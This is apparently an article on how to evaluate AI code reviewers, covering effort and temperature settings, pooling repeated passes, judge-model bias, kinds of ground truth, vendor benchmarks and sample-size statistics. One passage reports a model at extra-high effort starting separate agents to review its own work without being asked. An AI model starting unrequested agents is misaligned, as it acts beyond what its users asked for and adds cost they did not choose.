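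Software between the evaluator and the model can drop a setting without warning. OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models, ignores a temperature sent to Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. Until 22 June 2026 it also ignored the reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate "verbosity" setting did change effort. Anyone who used the reasoning-effort setting to compare effort levels on these models before that date ran the same configuration every time, and could easily have concluded that effort makes no difference.

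Some models reject unsupported settings with an error, which is at least easy to notice. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor confirmed that its coding tool still sent a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Amazon's cloud service, although the model no longer accepts one. According to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, OpenAI rejects an unsupported effort value when the request arrives, but with some other providers the value is converted or ignored. One way to check is to run a few tasks at the lowest and highest effort levels and compare the token counts. If they are about the same, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.

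### Recall at different levels of effort

OpenAI has published the most direct test of how much computation a reviewer needs. Trębacz and colleagues took problems that an earlier review model had found in OpenAI's codebase and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use to review the same code. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens used to generate the code. More computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. The researchers show recall in charts and give no percentages in the text.

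Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code written by Codex, and it fell faster on the Codex code as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. Another possible reason is that the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so on a quick read it may tend to miss the same bugs it missed while writing. Either way, an effort level that works well on human-written pull requests may miss more bugs on agent-written ones, so an evaluator should test both if the reviewer will see both.

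Results from OpenAI's deployed reviewer suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written ones. People may also be less inclined to act on comments about code they didn't write.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the sweep's test set contains only known problems, so if a larger budget led the reviewer to a new one, the test could not show whether the finding was correct. Recall could level off while the reviewer went on finding real bugs. The way OpenAI chose the problems also favours small budgets, because a review model had already found every one of them and the set probably leaves out many of the bugs that models find hardest. The sweep is good evidence that a small-budget review can recover the kinds of bugs models already catch, but much weaker evidence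 that it can recover subtle ones.

CodeRabbit found a clearer disadvantage to lower effort. In their test of Opus 4.8, Flores and Vijay set effort by the difficulty of the pull request and compared this default with a variant that always ran one level lower.

| Pull request | Default | Lower-effort variant |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Medium | Low |
| Minor | High | Medium |
| Major | Extra-high | High |

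The lower-effort variant's precision was four points lower and its actionable pass rate five points lower. A stricter reporting threshold would normally have raised precision while lowering recall, so a fall in both precision and pass rate suggests a worse reviewer. But five points is only five of the 100 pull requests, and a rerun alone might produce a gap that size. Flores and Vijay don't break the result down by difficulty, so it is also unclear which reduction in effort caused the drop. They still advise developers to start at high effort instead of extra-high.

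Anthropic says the accuracy of Opus 5's reviews holds at lower effort, and suggests a fast pass when the pull request opens and a more thorough one later. It gives no figures and doesn't say whether "accuracy" means recall, precision or both.

CodeRabbit's test of Opus 5 gives the claim some support. Across all comment types, the medium-effort configuration found more of the known issues than the high or extra-high ones, though a smaller share of its comments were right (26.4%, against 28.6% at extra-high). But CodeRabbit gave the model a "junior reviewer" profile at medium effort and a "senior reviewer" profile at the two higher levels, and the profile could account for the whole difference. The high-effort configuration also wrote fewer tokens per call than the medium one, which would be odd if only effort had changed. Running the junior profile at all three effort levels would show whether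 effort itself made a difference.

Across these tests, higher effort is linked to fewer false alarms more consistently than to higher recall. This is plausible if much of the extra work goes into checking possible problems that the model would have noticed anyway. An evaluator who reports only recall may therefore see little benefit from higher effort and miss the main benefit, which is fewer false alarms.

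The highest effort setting isn't always the best. Anthropic says that most of Fable 5.2's gain in capability is present at high effort, with uneven gains above that, and that max effort can make Opus 4.7 overthink some simpler tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model did best at high effort, not max, on Vending-Bench, which tests running a simulated business rather than coding. In a coding product, Anthropic has also seen Fable 5.2 at extra-high and max effort start separate agents to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 didn't do on the same tasks. Raising effort can therefore add unrequested review passes if the harness lets the model start separate agents.

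### Temperature and repeatability

People often set temperature to 0 hoping for the same output every time, but Anthropic says this never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. It doesn't explain why, but rounding is a common cause. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

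Even at temperature 0, an evaluator needs reruns to find out how much the score varies. A server handles many requests together, and it may group the additions in the model's calculations differently depending on how busy it is. The model's probabilities can then differ in their last digits. This only matters when two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, because the software may then pick a different one. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the review can change too. For agents, tools add more variation, for example when a test takes longer than usual and times out.

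### Pooling several reviews

This variation can be useful because a second pass may find bugs that the first one missed. How much a second pass adds depends on why the first pass missed them. If each pass independently finds bug i with probability pᵢ, then k passes find it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Pooled recall is the average of this probability over all known bugs.

Two hypothetical reviewers both have a single-pass recall of 40%. Reviewer A has a 40% chance of finding each bug. For Reviewer B, that chance is 80% for half the bugs and zero for the rest.

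| Passes pooled | Recall, A | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

Suppose reviewer A misses bugs by chance, while reviewer B misses them because it lacks the knowledge or the code to see them. More passes would fix A's misses, but B needs a better model or more of the repository. Two passes are enough to tell these cases apart, because A's second pass would find only 40% of the bugs from its first pass again, while B's would find 80%.

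False alarms accumulate too. Suppose there are 100 known bugs and each pass also raises 60 false alarms, of which 20 recur in every pass and 40 are new each time. One pass has a precision of 40%. Pooling three passes gives 140 false alarms, so precision falls to 36% for A and 26% for B. The evaluator could instead keep only the findings that appear in at least two of the three passes, which removes the one-off false alarms but leaves the 20 recurring ones.

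| Rule for three passes | A: recall | A: precision | B: recall | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every finding | 78% | 36% | 50% | 26% |
| Keep findings that appear at least twice | 35% | 64% | 45% | 69% |

The voting rule lowers A's recall below that of a single pass because it discards most of the correct findings that A makes only occasionally. It raises both recall and precision for B, whose correct findings recur across passes. A team that needs high recall and has a good filter should pool the findings from all passes and then filter them.

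Zeng and colleagues tested pooling on their benchmark, SWR-Bench, which has 1,000 pull requests, half with no known problem. They ran a Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewer ten times on each pull request, then merged the reports with one more model call. The merging step was supposed to keep problems that appeared in several reports and drop doubtful ones.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
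| One pass | 13.9% | 15.3% | 16.9% |
| Ten passes, merged | 30.4% | 21.9% | About 17% |

The last precision figure follows from the other two in its row. Pooling more than doubled recall with no loss of precision, but false alarms also more than doubled, from roughly 650 to 1,400, given the benchmark's roughly 950 known problems. The additional findings were about as likely to be correct as the original ones, so pooling looks more useful here than in the invented case.

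The gain was still much smaller than it would have been if every problem had the same 13.9% chance of being found in each pass. In that case, ten independent passes would find about 78% of the problems. The merging step may have discarded some correct findings, but a more likely reason for most of the gap is that many problems had almost no chance of being found. Both recall figures would be nearly the same if the model had a 46% chance per pass of finding each of about 30% of the problems and no chance of finding the rest.

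Another result from Zeng and colleagues shows that chance also affects which problems a model finds. Only 27 known problems turned up in all five runs of one model. If every problem had been equally likely to be found, fewer than two would have turned up every time, even at the highest single-pass recall in the study. If chance had played no part, all five runs would have found the same problems, normally a hundred or more. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding of code review may be superficial. But their ground truth also includes many matters of taste, such as a different way to structure the code, and a model may raise one of those in one run and not in the next without having misunderstood anything.

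Comparing models with different numbers of passes can reverse their ranking. With one pass each, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 19.4% and Flash had 15.3%. With ten merged passes, Flash scored 21.9%, beating Pro's single pass. That comparison may suit a buyer who cares only about results and cost, but it doesn't show that Flash is the better model. Some products run several passes internally, so an evaluator who compares a product with a bare model call may unknowingly be comparing several passes with one.

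More passes and more effort also draw on the same token budget. If a high-effort review uses seven times as many tokens as a low-effort one, as in Hallie's illustration, the evaluator could run seven low-effort passes instead. For a reviewer like A, the seven passes would probably find more issues. For one like B, they would mostly repeat the same findings, and it would be better to use the tokens on a high-effort pass that opens more files.

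## Scoring findings the same way for every configuration

Extra passes and higher effort change how many findings a reviewer submits and how it words them, so a scorer can make more mistakes on one configuration's output than on another's. Suppose two configurations each find 60% of the bugs. If the scorer misses 5% of the correct matches from both, they tie at 57%. If it misses 5% from one and 15% from the other, they score 57% and 51%, and the six-point difference comes entirely from scoring errors.

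### Deciding what counts as a match

Benchmarks differ in how strict their matching rules are. *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*, from Qodo, which sells automated review, counts a comment only if it describes the problem accurately and gives the right file and line. A location rule can penalize a reviewer with repository access, which may attach a bug to the distant code that causes it. Zhang and colleagues are more lenient in the part of CodeReviewBench that tracks real pull requests, giving full credit to a suggestion that catches part of a problem.

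In SWE-PRBench, Kumar has a judge model label each comment as confirmed (a human reviewer raised the same issue), plausible (correct, but no human raised it) or fabricated. Software then pairs each confirmed comment with at most one human comment, so duplicates earn no extra credit. Next, it compares the wording of the comments that are still unpaired, except fabricated ones, with the remaining human comments. A pair needs a similarity score of at least 0.30, and a comment gets 0.15 just for being on the right file. Kumar chose 0.30 because he found no correct pairs below it, but that doesn't show that the pairs above it are correct.

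Loose matching inflates measured recall more for reviewers that report more findings. Suppose a reviewer really finds 40% of the bugs, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the finding-bug pairs it should reject. With 5 irrelevant findings per pull request, each missed bug has a 4.9% chance of a false match (1 − 0.99⁵), so measured recall is about 43%. With 25 irrelevant findings, the chance is 22% and measured recall is about 53%.

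One safeguard is to require judges to quote their evidence. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), human judges could count a concern as covered only if they quoted a passage of the review that raised the same concern in the same direction. This matters because a model can flag faulty code without identifying the fault. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models on hardware designs, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

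Model judges also have biases. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) cites earlier research in which they tended to favour longer answers and their own output. The two judges in *RTLReviewBench* scored each explanation without the name of the model that wrote it, but each still gave higher scores to models from its own developer. The difference was as much as 9 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

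### Measuring agreement with the judge

Two raters will sometimes agree by chance, so raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. To check the SWE-PRBench judge, Kumar relabelled 30 comments, ten from each of the judge's three categories, using the published rubric and without seeing the judge's verdicts. Kumar's labels matched the judge's on 25 of the 30 (83.3%). Because the judge's labels were evenly split among three categories, chance agreement is one third, and kappa is (0.833 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.75. That is respectable, but with only 30 comments the true value could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.9.

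Kumar's main judge was GPT-5.2. When he had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 127 comments as well, the two models agreed on 78.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.616. About half of the drop in kappa from 0.75 comes from higher chance agreement, since the labels were less evenly split. Scores from both judges fell as Kumar added context. But GPT-4o-mini had written all 127 comments, so this check can't show whether either judge favours particular models, and Kumar accepts that a mild bias of that kind is possible.

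Two model judges can agree and still be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, pairs of judges from different companies had kappas of 0.82 to 0.90, but the main judge's kappa with human experts was 0.71. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but models may well make the same mistakes.

The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two security researchers checked 50 of a judge's decisions and agreed with 48. In the other two, the judge had rejected correct matches. Such errors slightly lower measured recall, and they would distort a comparison if the judge wrongly rejected one configuration's findings more often than another's.

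### Output that the scorer can't read

SWE-PRBench requires reviews in JSON. If the software still can't read a review after one retry, that pull request scores zero. If it can't read the judge's answer, it halves the score.

Out of about 300 reviews per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 11 scores set to zero and Llama 3.3 70B had 30 scores halved. According to Kumar, leaving out Haiku's failures would raise its average score by about 0.006 and change no ranks. Llama would still come last without its penalties. But the same number of failures could distort a comparison of configurations. If all 11 of Haiku's failures had occurred with one of the three context packages, each used for 100 reviews, they would have cut Haiku's score with that package by about 11%.

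Giving an unreadable review a zero is fair if the score describes a product, since the user gets nothing from that review. The zero is less useful for measuring how well a model finds bugs, so an evaluator should also report recall on only the readable reviews. Halving a score because the judge's answer was unreadable is hard to defend, and rerunning the judge would be better.

### Four kinds of ground truth

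SWE-PRBench relies on comments that human reviewers wrote at the time. Qodo has a model inject bugs into real pull requests. *AACR-Bench* starts from human comments and adds problems that models found and engineers confirmed. c-CRAB, from *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), uses executable tests to check whether acting on a review fixes the code.

| Ground truth | What a high score shows | Configurations it favours |
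|---|---|---|
| Human comments (SWE-PRBench) | The reviewer raises what people raised | Those that comment on the same range of topics as people |
| Injected bugs (Qodo) | It finds planted bugs and breaches of coding rules | Those that read the repository's rules and report breaches |
| Completed list (*AACR-Bench*) | It finds problems that people or certain models had already found | Those that resemble the reviewers that supplied the list |
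| Executable tests (c-CRAB) | Its comments lead a coding agent to the change a human wanted | Those that propose specific fixes |

Human review comments miss many problems. *AACR-Bench* started with 391 human comments and ended with a list of 1,505 problems, after six models wrote additional comments and at least two engineers checked each one. Model-written comments make up 74% of the final list, and all five models the benchmark tests are among the six that wrote them. A new model, or a new configuration of an old one, would get no credit for finding bugs that are not on the list.

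Injecting bugs gives an evaluator more control, because the location of each one is known. Qodo first has a model break the repository's coding rules in each of 100 pull requests, then add one to three functional bugs. The full list has 580 problems, of which at most 300 are functional bugs. A configuration told to report only bugs would therefore have a recall of at most about half, even if it caught every bug.

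c-CRAB avoids the need for a judge during scoring. A coding agent receives the review and revises the code, and the benchmark then runs a test based on a human reviewer's comment. In one case, a human wanted a database field with no length limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it. A model judge counted that as a match, but the code failed the test, which looks for the unlimited field type.

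This strictness can make a valid fix fail because it differs from the expected one. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check how it behaves, while the other 192 mostly inspect its text or structure.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behaviour tests passed | Structure tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% |
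| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% |

Codex matched Claude Code on the behaviour tests with a quarter as many comments, and scored lower overall only because it did worse on the structure tests. The human reviewers' score of 100% isn't a fair comparison, because Zhang, Ruan and colleagues kept only the human comments that their coding agent had successfully acted on. Evaluators who use this method should also run the coding agent with an empty review, so that they don't credit the reviewer for tests the agent passes unaided.

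The choice of ground truth can reorder a leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues ranked 11 review products twice, once against an expert list and once by whether developers acted on the products' comments. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for precision but −0.05 for F1, so a product's F1 rank in one did not predict its F1 rank in the other.

### Real bugs that are missing from the list

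Greptile, a vendor, built the first version of the expert list in that comparison from 50 pull requests, Augment added to it, and Zhang and colleagues revised it again. The list has 136 problems, but they still found 41 groups of comments in which at least three independent products raised the same unlisted concern. Some of these concerns were minor, but others were plainly bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten products reported.

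Most scorers treat such findings as false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which uses planted errors, even a correct report of a pre-existing defect counts against the reviewer. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* does not report precision for this reason. Kumar's "plausible" label partly fixes the problem, but his formula still deducts points when more than 70% of a review's comments are plausible.

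The penalty falls hardest on the most thorough configuration. Here is an invented test with 100 listed bugs.

| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 80 | 150 |
| Match a listed bug | 40 | 60 |
| Real, but not on the list | 4 | 45 |
| Wrong | 36 | 45 |
| Measured precision | 50% | 40% |
| Precision with all real bugs counted | 55% | 70% |

A appears 10 points more precise than B but is actually 15 points less precise. Completing the list also changes recall. An incomplete list overstates recall only for a reviewer that finds a smaller share of the missing bugs than of the listed ones, though Zhang and colleagues state the claim without that condition. If B also found A's four unlisted bugs, the completed list has 145 entries, A's recall falls from 40% to 30%, and B's rises from 60% to 72%.

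### Vendors' own benchmarks

In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (2026), Jai of DeepSource surveyed the benchmarks review vendors had published and found that each vendor came first in its own. Jai acknowledges that DeepSource also sells review tools and runs its own benchmark. Without accusing anyone of cheating, Jai argues that a vendor makes dozens of small decisions about repositories, bugs and partial matches, and tends to make them in ways that suit its own product.

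Jai's main example is Greptile, which reported 82% recall for its own product but scored 45% when Augment tested it on the same repositories. The ground truth changed between the two tests, which weakens this as evidence of bias. Greptile's test had one known bug per pull request. Utture (2025), in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*, explains that Augment read each pull request, compared it with tool outputs and added missing problems. Augment's product then came first, with 55% recall and 65% precision. Utture doesn't say which tools' outputs Augment used. If they included its own, its product's findings helped determine the ground truth.

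Jai also objects that a model invented Qodo's bugs and that Qodo hadn't published the list. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* responds to criticisms of this kind without naming DeepSource. Qodo says that people validated the injected problems and that it publishes its method, scoring rules and review outputs. This doesn't clearly settle the complaint about the list. Qodo concedes that the benchmark is vendor-run and that injected bugs may differ from natural ones.

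Vendor results can still be useful when the outputs are public, because someone else can rescore them. DeepSource publishes its judge's individual verdicts and hides product names from the judge, though Jai says nobody outside the company has verified the results.

### Checking the scorer

Before judging, the evaluator should remove model and product names, put all findings in the same plain format and shuffle them. Confidence ratings and headings can also reveal which configuration produced a finding. The evaluator can also give the judge each configuration's findings with the bug list from an unrelated pull request. Almost any match will be false, so this shows whether longer reviews receive undeserved credit.

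People should then rate a random sample of unmatched findings from every arm, without knowing which arm each came from. METR similarly didn't tell maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each patch they reviewed. In the invented test, a sample of 30 unmatched findings per arm might contain 3 real bugs from A and 15 from B. Applying those shares to all the unmatched findings gives precision of 55% for A and 70% for B. Combining the samples would apply the shared rate of 30% to both arms, putting A at 65% and B at 58%, which is still the wrong order.

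Finally, a second judge from a different company should rescore every configuration. The evaluator should check how often the two judges agree and compare the gap between configurations under each. If configuration B leads A in recall by 8 points with one judge and 7 with the other, the choice of judge hardly affects the comparison. If the second judge puts A ahead, people need to settle the disputed matches before a configuration effect is reported.

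## Deciding how many tasks and repeat runs are needed

Even with a perfect scorer, one configuration can by chance beat another by several points. An evaluator can rerun a configuration to measure how much its score varies, then use that variation to work out how many tasks and runs a comparison needs.

### Why two unchanged runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of three open models, two harnesses and two temperatures, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

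Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. Standard deviations at that setting were about 1.0 to 1.8 points, so the abstract's statement that they exceed 1.5 "even at temperature 0" holds for only about half of those configurations. The setting did change some averages, including DeepSWE-preview's, which fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the behaviour being measured.

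Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text, and an early difference can change the rest of the run. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, working on Django's Paginator class, began with the same 93 tokens. The first run then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, and eventually failed because it inserted its code in the wrong place. The second wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and passed.

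A longer task gives such differences more steps to grow. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier for this reason, but they didn't compare tasks of different lengths. Longer tasks may also be noisier simply because models fail them more often, since a model that passes nearly everything has little room to vary. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GLM-4.5 Air passed 94.9% of short tasks but only 66.7% of the longest ones.

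Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does, because most of the changes between pass and fail cancel out. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 that all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet 32.7% of the tasks passed in at least one run.

If a configuration's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). Two runs of the same configuration will then differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, so a 2-point gain from a single run of each configuration is very weak evidence of an improvement.

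### Comparing the same tasks

Both configurations should attempt the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set and the evaluator can compare them task by task. Here is an invented result for 200 tasks.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 114 | 6 |
| A fails | 20 | 60 |

A passes 120 tasks (60%) and B passes 134 (67%). The 174 tasks on which they agree don't help determine which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 26, of which B passes 20 and A passes 6. If a fair coin decided each of those 26 tasks, the split would be at least this uneven 0.9% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for B's lead.

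The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If a share d of n tasks flips and the measured difference is D, then:

standard error of the difference = √((d − D²) / n)

Here d is 0.13 and D is 0.07, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the 7-point lead, or about 2 to 12 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give a standard error of 4.8 points, and the interval would then include zero.

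The scores alone don't determine the test result. If B solved 37 tasks that A failed, and A solved 23 that B failed, they would still score 60% and 67%, but a fair coin would produce a split that uneven about 9% of the time. Published results should therefore include the outcome of each task.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two models with similar scores near p. It is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of tasks. At 60% on 500 tasks, that is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points could easily be luck.

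### How many tasks

When the true difference is small, D² hardly matters and the standard error is about √(d/n). A measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the usual 5% level. A true difference of exactly that size would reach the mark only half the time, because the measured value is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To reach it four times in five, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of tasks needed to detect a difference D is therefore:

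n ≈ 7.8 × d / D²

The table uses a flip rate of 13%, the median for reruns on a set of hard tasks tested by Liu and Han.

| Tasks | Standard error | Difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5.4 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| 445 | 1.7 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 3 points |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many tasks. An evaluator can estimate d from a small pilot, but should count tasks whose results flip between the two configurations as well as between reruns, since different models may disagree on more tasks than two runs of one model do.

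The first row is too optimistic. If only 13% of tasks flip, the two scores can't differ by more than 13 points. On 45 tasks, that is about six flips, the minimum for McNemar's test to reach significance, and all six would have to go in the same direction. Liu and Han calculate that with the exact test and a 14% flip rate, the chance of detecting a difference on 45 tasks is at most 62%. Forty-five tasks can still be enough to detect a much better model, because it would produce more flips.

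### More tasks or more reruns

Reruns average out the luck in each attempt, but they can't show how the configurations would do on other tasks. If B is really better at database bugs and worse at date handling, its average lead depends on how many of each the benchmark contains. Miller's formula separates these two sources of error. With k runs of each configuration, it can be written as:

standard error = √((L + R/k) / n)

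L measures how much the true gap between the configurations varies from task to task, and R is the rerun noise of both configurations combined. The table below uses invented values of 0.03 for L and 0.10 for R, which add up to the 13% used above.

| Tasks | Runs of each configuration | Attempts per configuration | Difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 45 | 15 points |
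| 45 | 5 | 225 | 9 points |
| 45 | 20 | 900 | 8 points |
| 225 | 1 | 225 | 7 points |
| 445 | 1 | 445 | 5 points |
| 445 | 5 | 2,225 | 3 points |

Running 225 different tasks once each gives a more precise estimate than running 45 tasks five times each, although both take 225 attempts. Adding tasks is better than repeating runs whenever the new tasks are equally relevant and cost the same to run, because new tasks reduce both the error from task selection and the error from run-to-run variation. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Running about 610 questions once each would achieve the same precision with less than a third of the attempts.

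But the supply of suitable tasks is limited, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Reruns can then help a lot. Wang found that rerun noise is typically larger than the task-to-task variation in a paired comparison. In one comparison of two training runs that began from the same model, averaging five results per task raised the measured difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Those results came from successive versions of each model during training, not from true reruns. Two models this similar also probably differ little from task to task, so comparisons of less similar models may gain less.

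Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each configuration, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Their calculation includes only rerun noise, so it applies only to a difference on those particular 500 tasks. If L were 0.03, even unlimited reruns on 500 tasks could not reliably detect a difference across tasks in general smaller than about 2.2 points. For a team that cares only about a fixed list of tasks, the difference on those tasks is still the right one to measure.

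Four runs per condition can be enough to detect a moderate effect. Shepard and Albrecht (2026) ran one model on SWE-bench Verified four times under each of three conditions in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*. The model averaged 33.0% with a guidance file refined by trial and error, 28.3% with a simpler file and 25.5% with none. If scores under each condition had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference between two four-run averages would have a standard error of 1.1 points, so rerun noise is unlikely to explain the 4.7-point gain over the simpler file.

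Running 500 tasks four times each gives 2,000 results, but results from the same task are not independent. The evaluator should therefore average each task's results over its runs, then compute the confidence interval from the 500 averages.

To be useful, extra tasks also need to be the right kind. In *Beyond pass@1*, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored about the same on short tasks (74.7% and 75.8%), but Llama led by 20 points on the longest ones. Adding more short tasks would not have revealed that lead.

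### Bugs in the same pull request

Counting each known bug as a separate task can mislead when measuring review recall, because bugs in one pull request often share a cause or a file, and a reviewer that opens the right file may find several at once. In an invented test with 40 known bugs, configuration A finds 18 and configuration B finds 25, a difference of 17.5 percentage points.

| Pull request | Known bugs | Found by A | Found by B | B's extra bugs | Expected at +17.5 points | Leftover |
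|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1.40 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.05 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.70 | −1.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

Suppose B alone finds eight of the bugs and A alone finds one. Treating all 40 bugs as independent gives a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% interval from about 4 to 31 points, so B looks better.

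The clustered calculation instead squares the leftovers, adds the squares (18.5), takes the square root (4.3) and divides by the 40 bugs, giving a standard error of 10.8 points. The interval then runs from about −4 to 39, so B's lead is no longer statistically significant. With only ten pull requests, even that interval is somewhat too narrow. Five of B's seven extra bugs came from the first pull request, and without it B leads by only 18 bugs to 16.

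The correction can be large on real data too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error. On another reading test, grouping raised it by only 10%.

A bootstrap estimates the same interval without a formula. The evaluator draws whole pull requests at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many as the original, then recalculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

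If the conclusion is meant to cover other repositories, the evaluator should draw whole repositories instead. Kodus's 136 bugs came from only five repositories, which is too few for a dependable interval by this method, but the evaluator can still say which configuration did better on those five.

### Crossing models with harnesses

A crossed design runs every model in every harness on the same tasks. It can detect an interaction, where the effect of the harness depends on the model. In this invented example, changing the harness also changes which model scores highest.

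| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| Model B | 62% | 60% | −2 points |

The average change is +2 points, which describes neither model well. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, or 8 points. On 445 tasks with a 13% flip rate, each change has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the errors in the two changes are independent, the standard error is 1.2 points for their average and 2.4 points for the interaction. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many tasks as detecting an average effect of the same size.

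Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested three harnesses with five models on 139 general-assistant questions, planning three attempts at each. In an analysis planned in advance, a regression that gave each question its own difficulty fit the data better when the harness effect could differ by model, regardless of how Starace handled runs affected by a software fault. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 points with the affected runs excluded, or 14 points with them counted as failures. One harness also had different tools from the other two.

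Starace measures each gap as the best harness's score minus the worst's, so it can't be negative. Even three identical harnesses would usually show a gap, so an interval that excludes zero isn't evidence of a harness effect. The regression is better evidence because it compares the pattern with what chance would produce.

### Which source of variation limits a ranking

Generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing, estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in results. Srinivasan applied it to long agent tasks in *Deployment decision reliability* (2026). According to Liu and Han, Srinivasan found that average differences between agents explained under 3% of the variation in outcomes, while the interaction between agent and task explained 7% to 23%.

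The agents may have differed widely in pass rate even though they explain only 3% of the variation in results. For example, the gap between two agents that pass 52% and 68% of tasks explains only 2.7% of the variation in individual passes and failures, because tasks differ so much. The larger interaction between agents and tasks means that agents have different strengths, so a ranking from a few tasks could easily change on a new set.

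Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, extend this method to harnesses. They define reliability as the share of variation in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. For models tested on t tasks in h harnesses:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. MT is the interaction between model and task, MH is the interaction between model and harness, and E is all remaining variation. More tasks shrink MT/t and the last term, but only more harnesses shrink MH/h.

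A leaderboard can rank fixed pairs of model and harness reliably but still rank the models themselves poorly. Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for the pairs but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability for models would rise by at most about 0.10.

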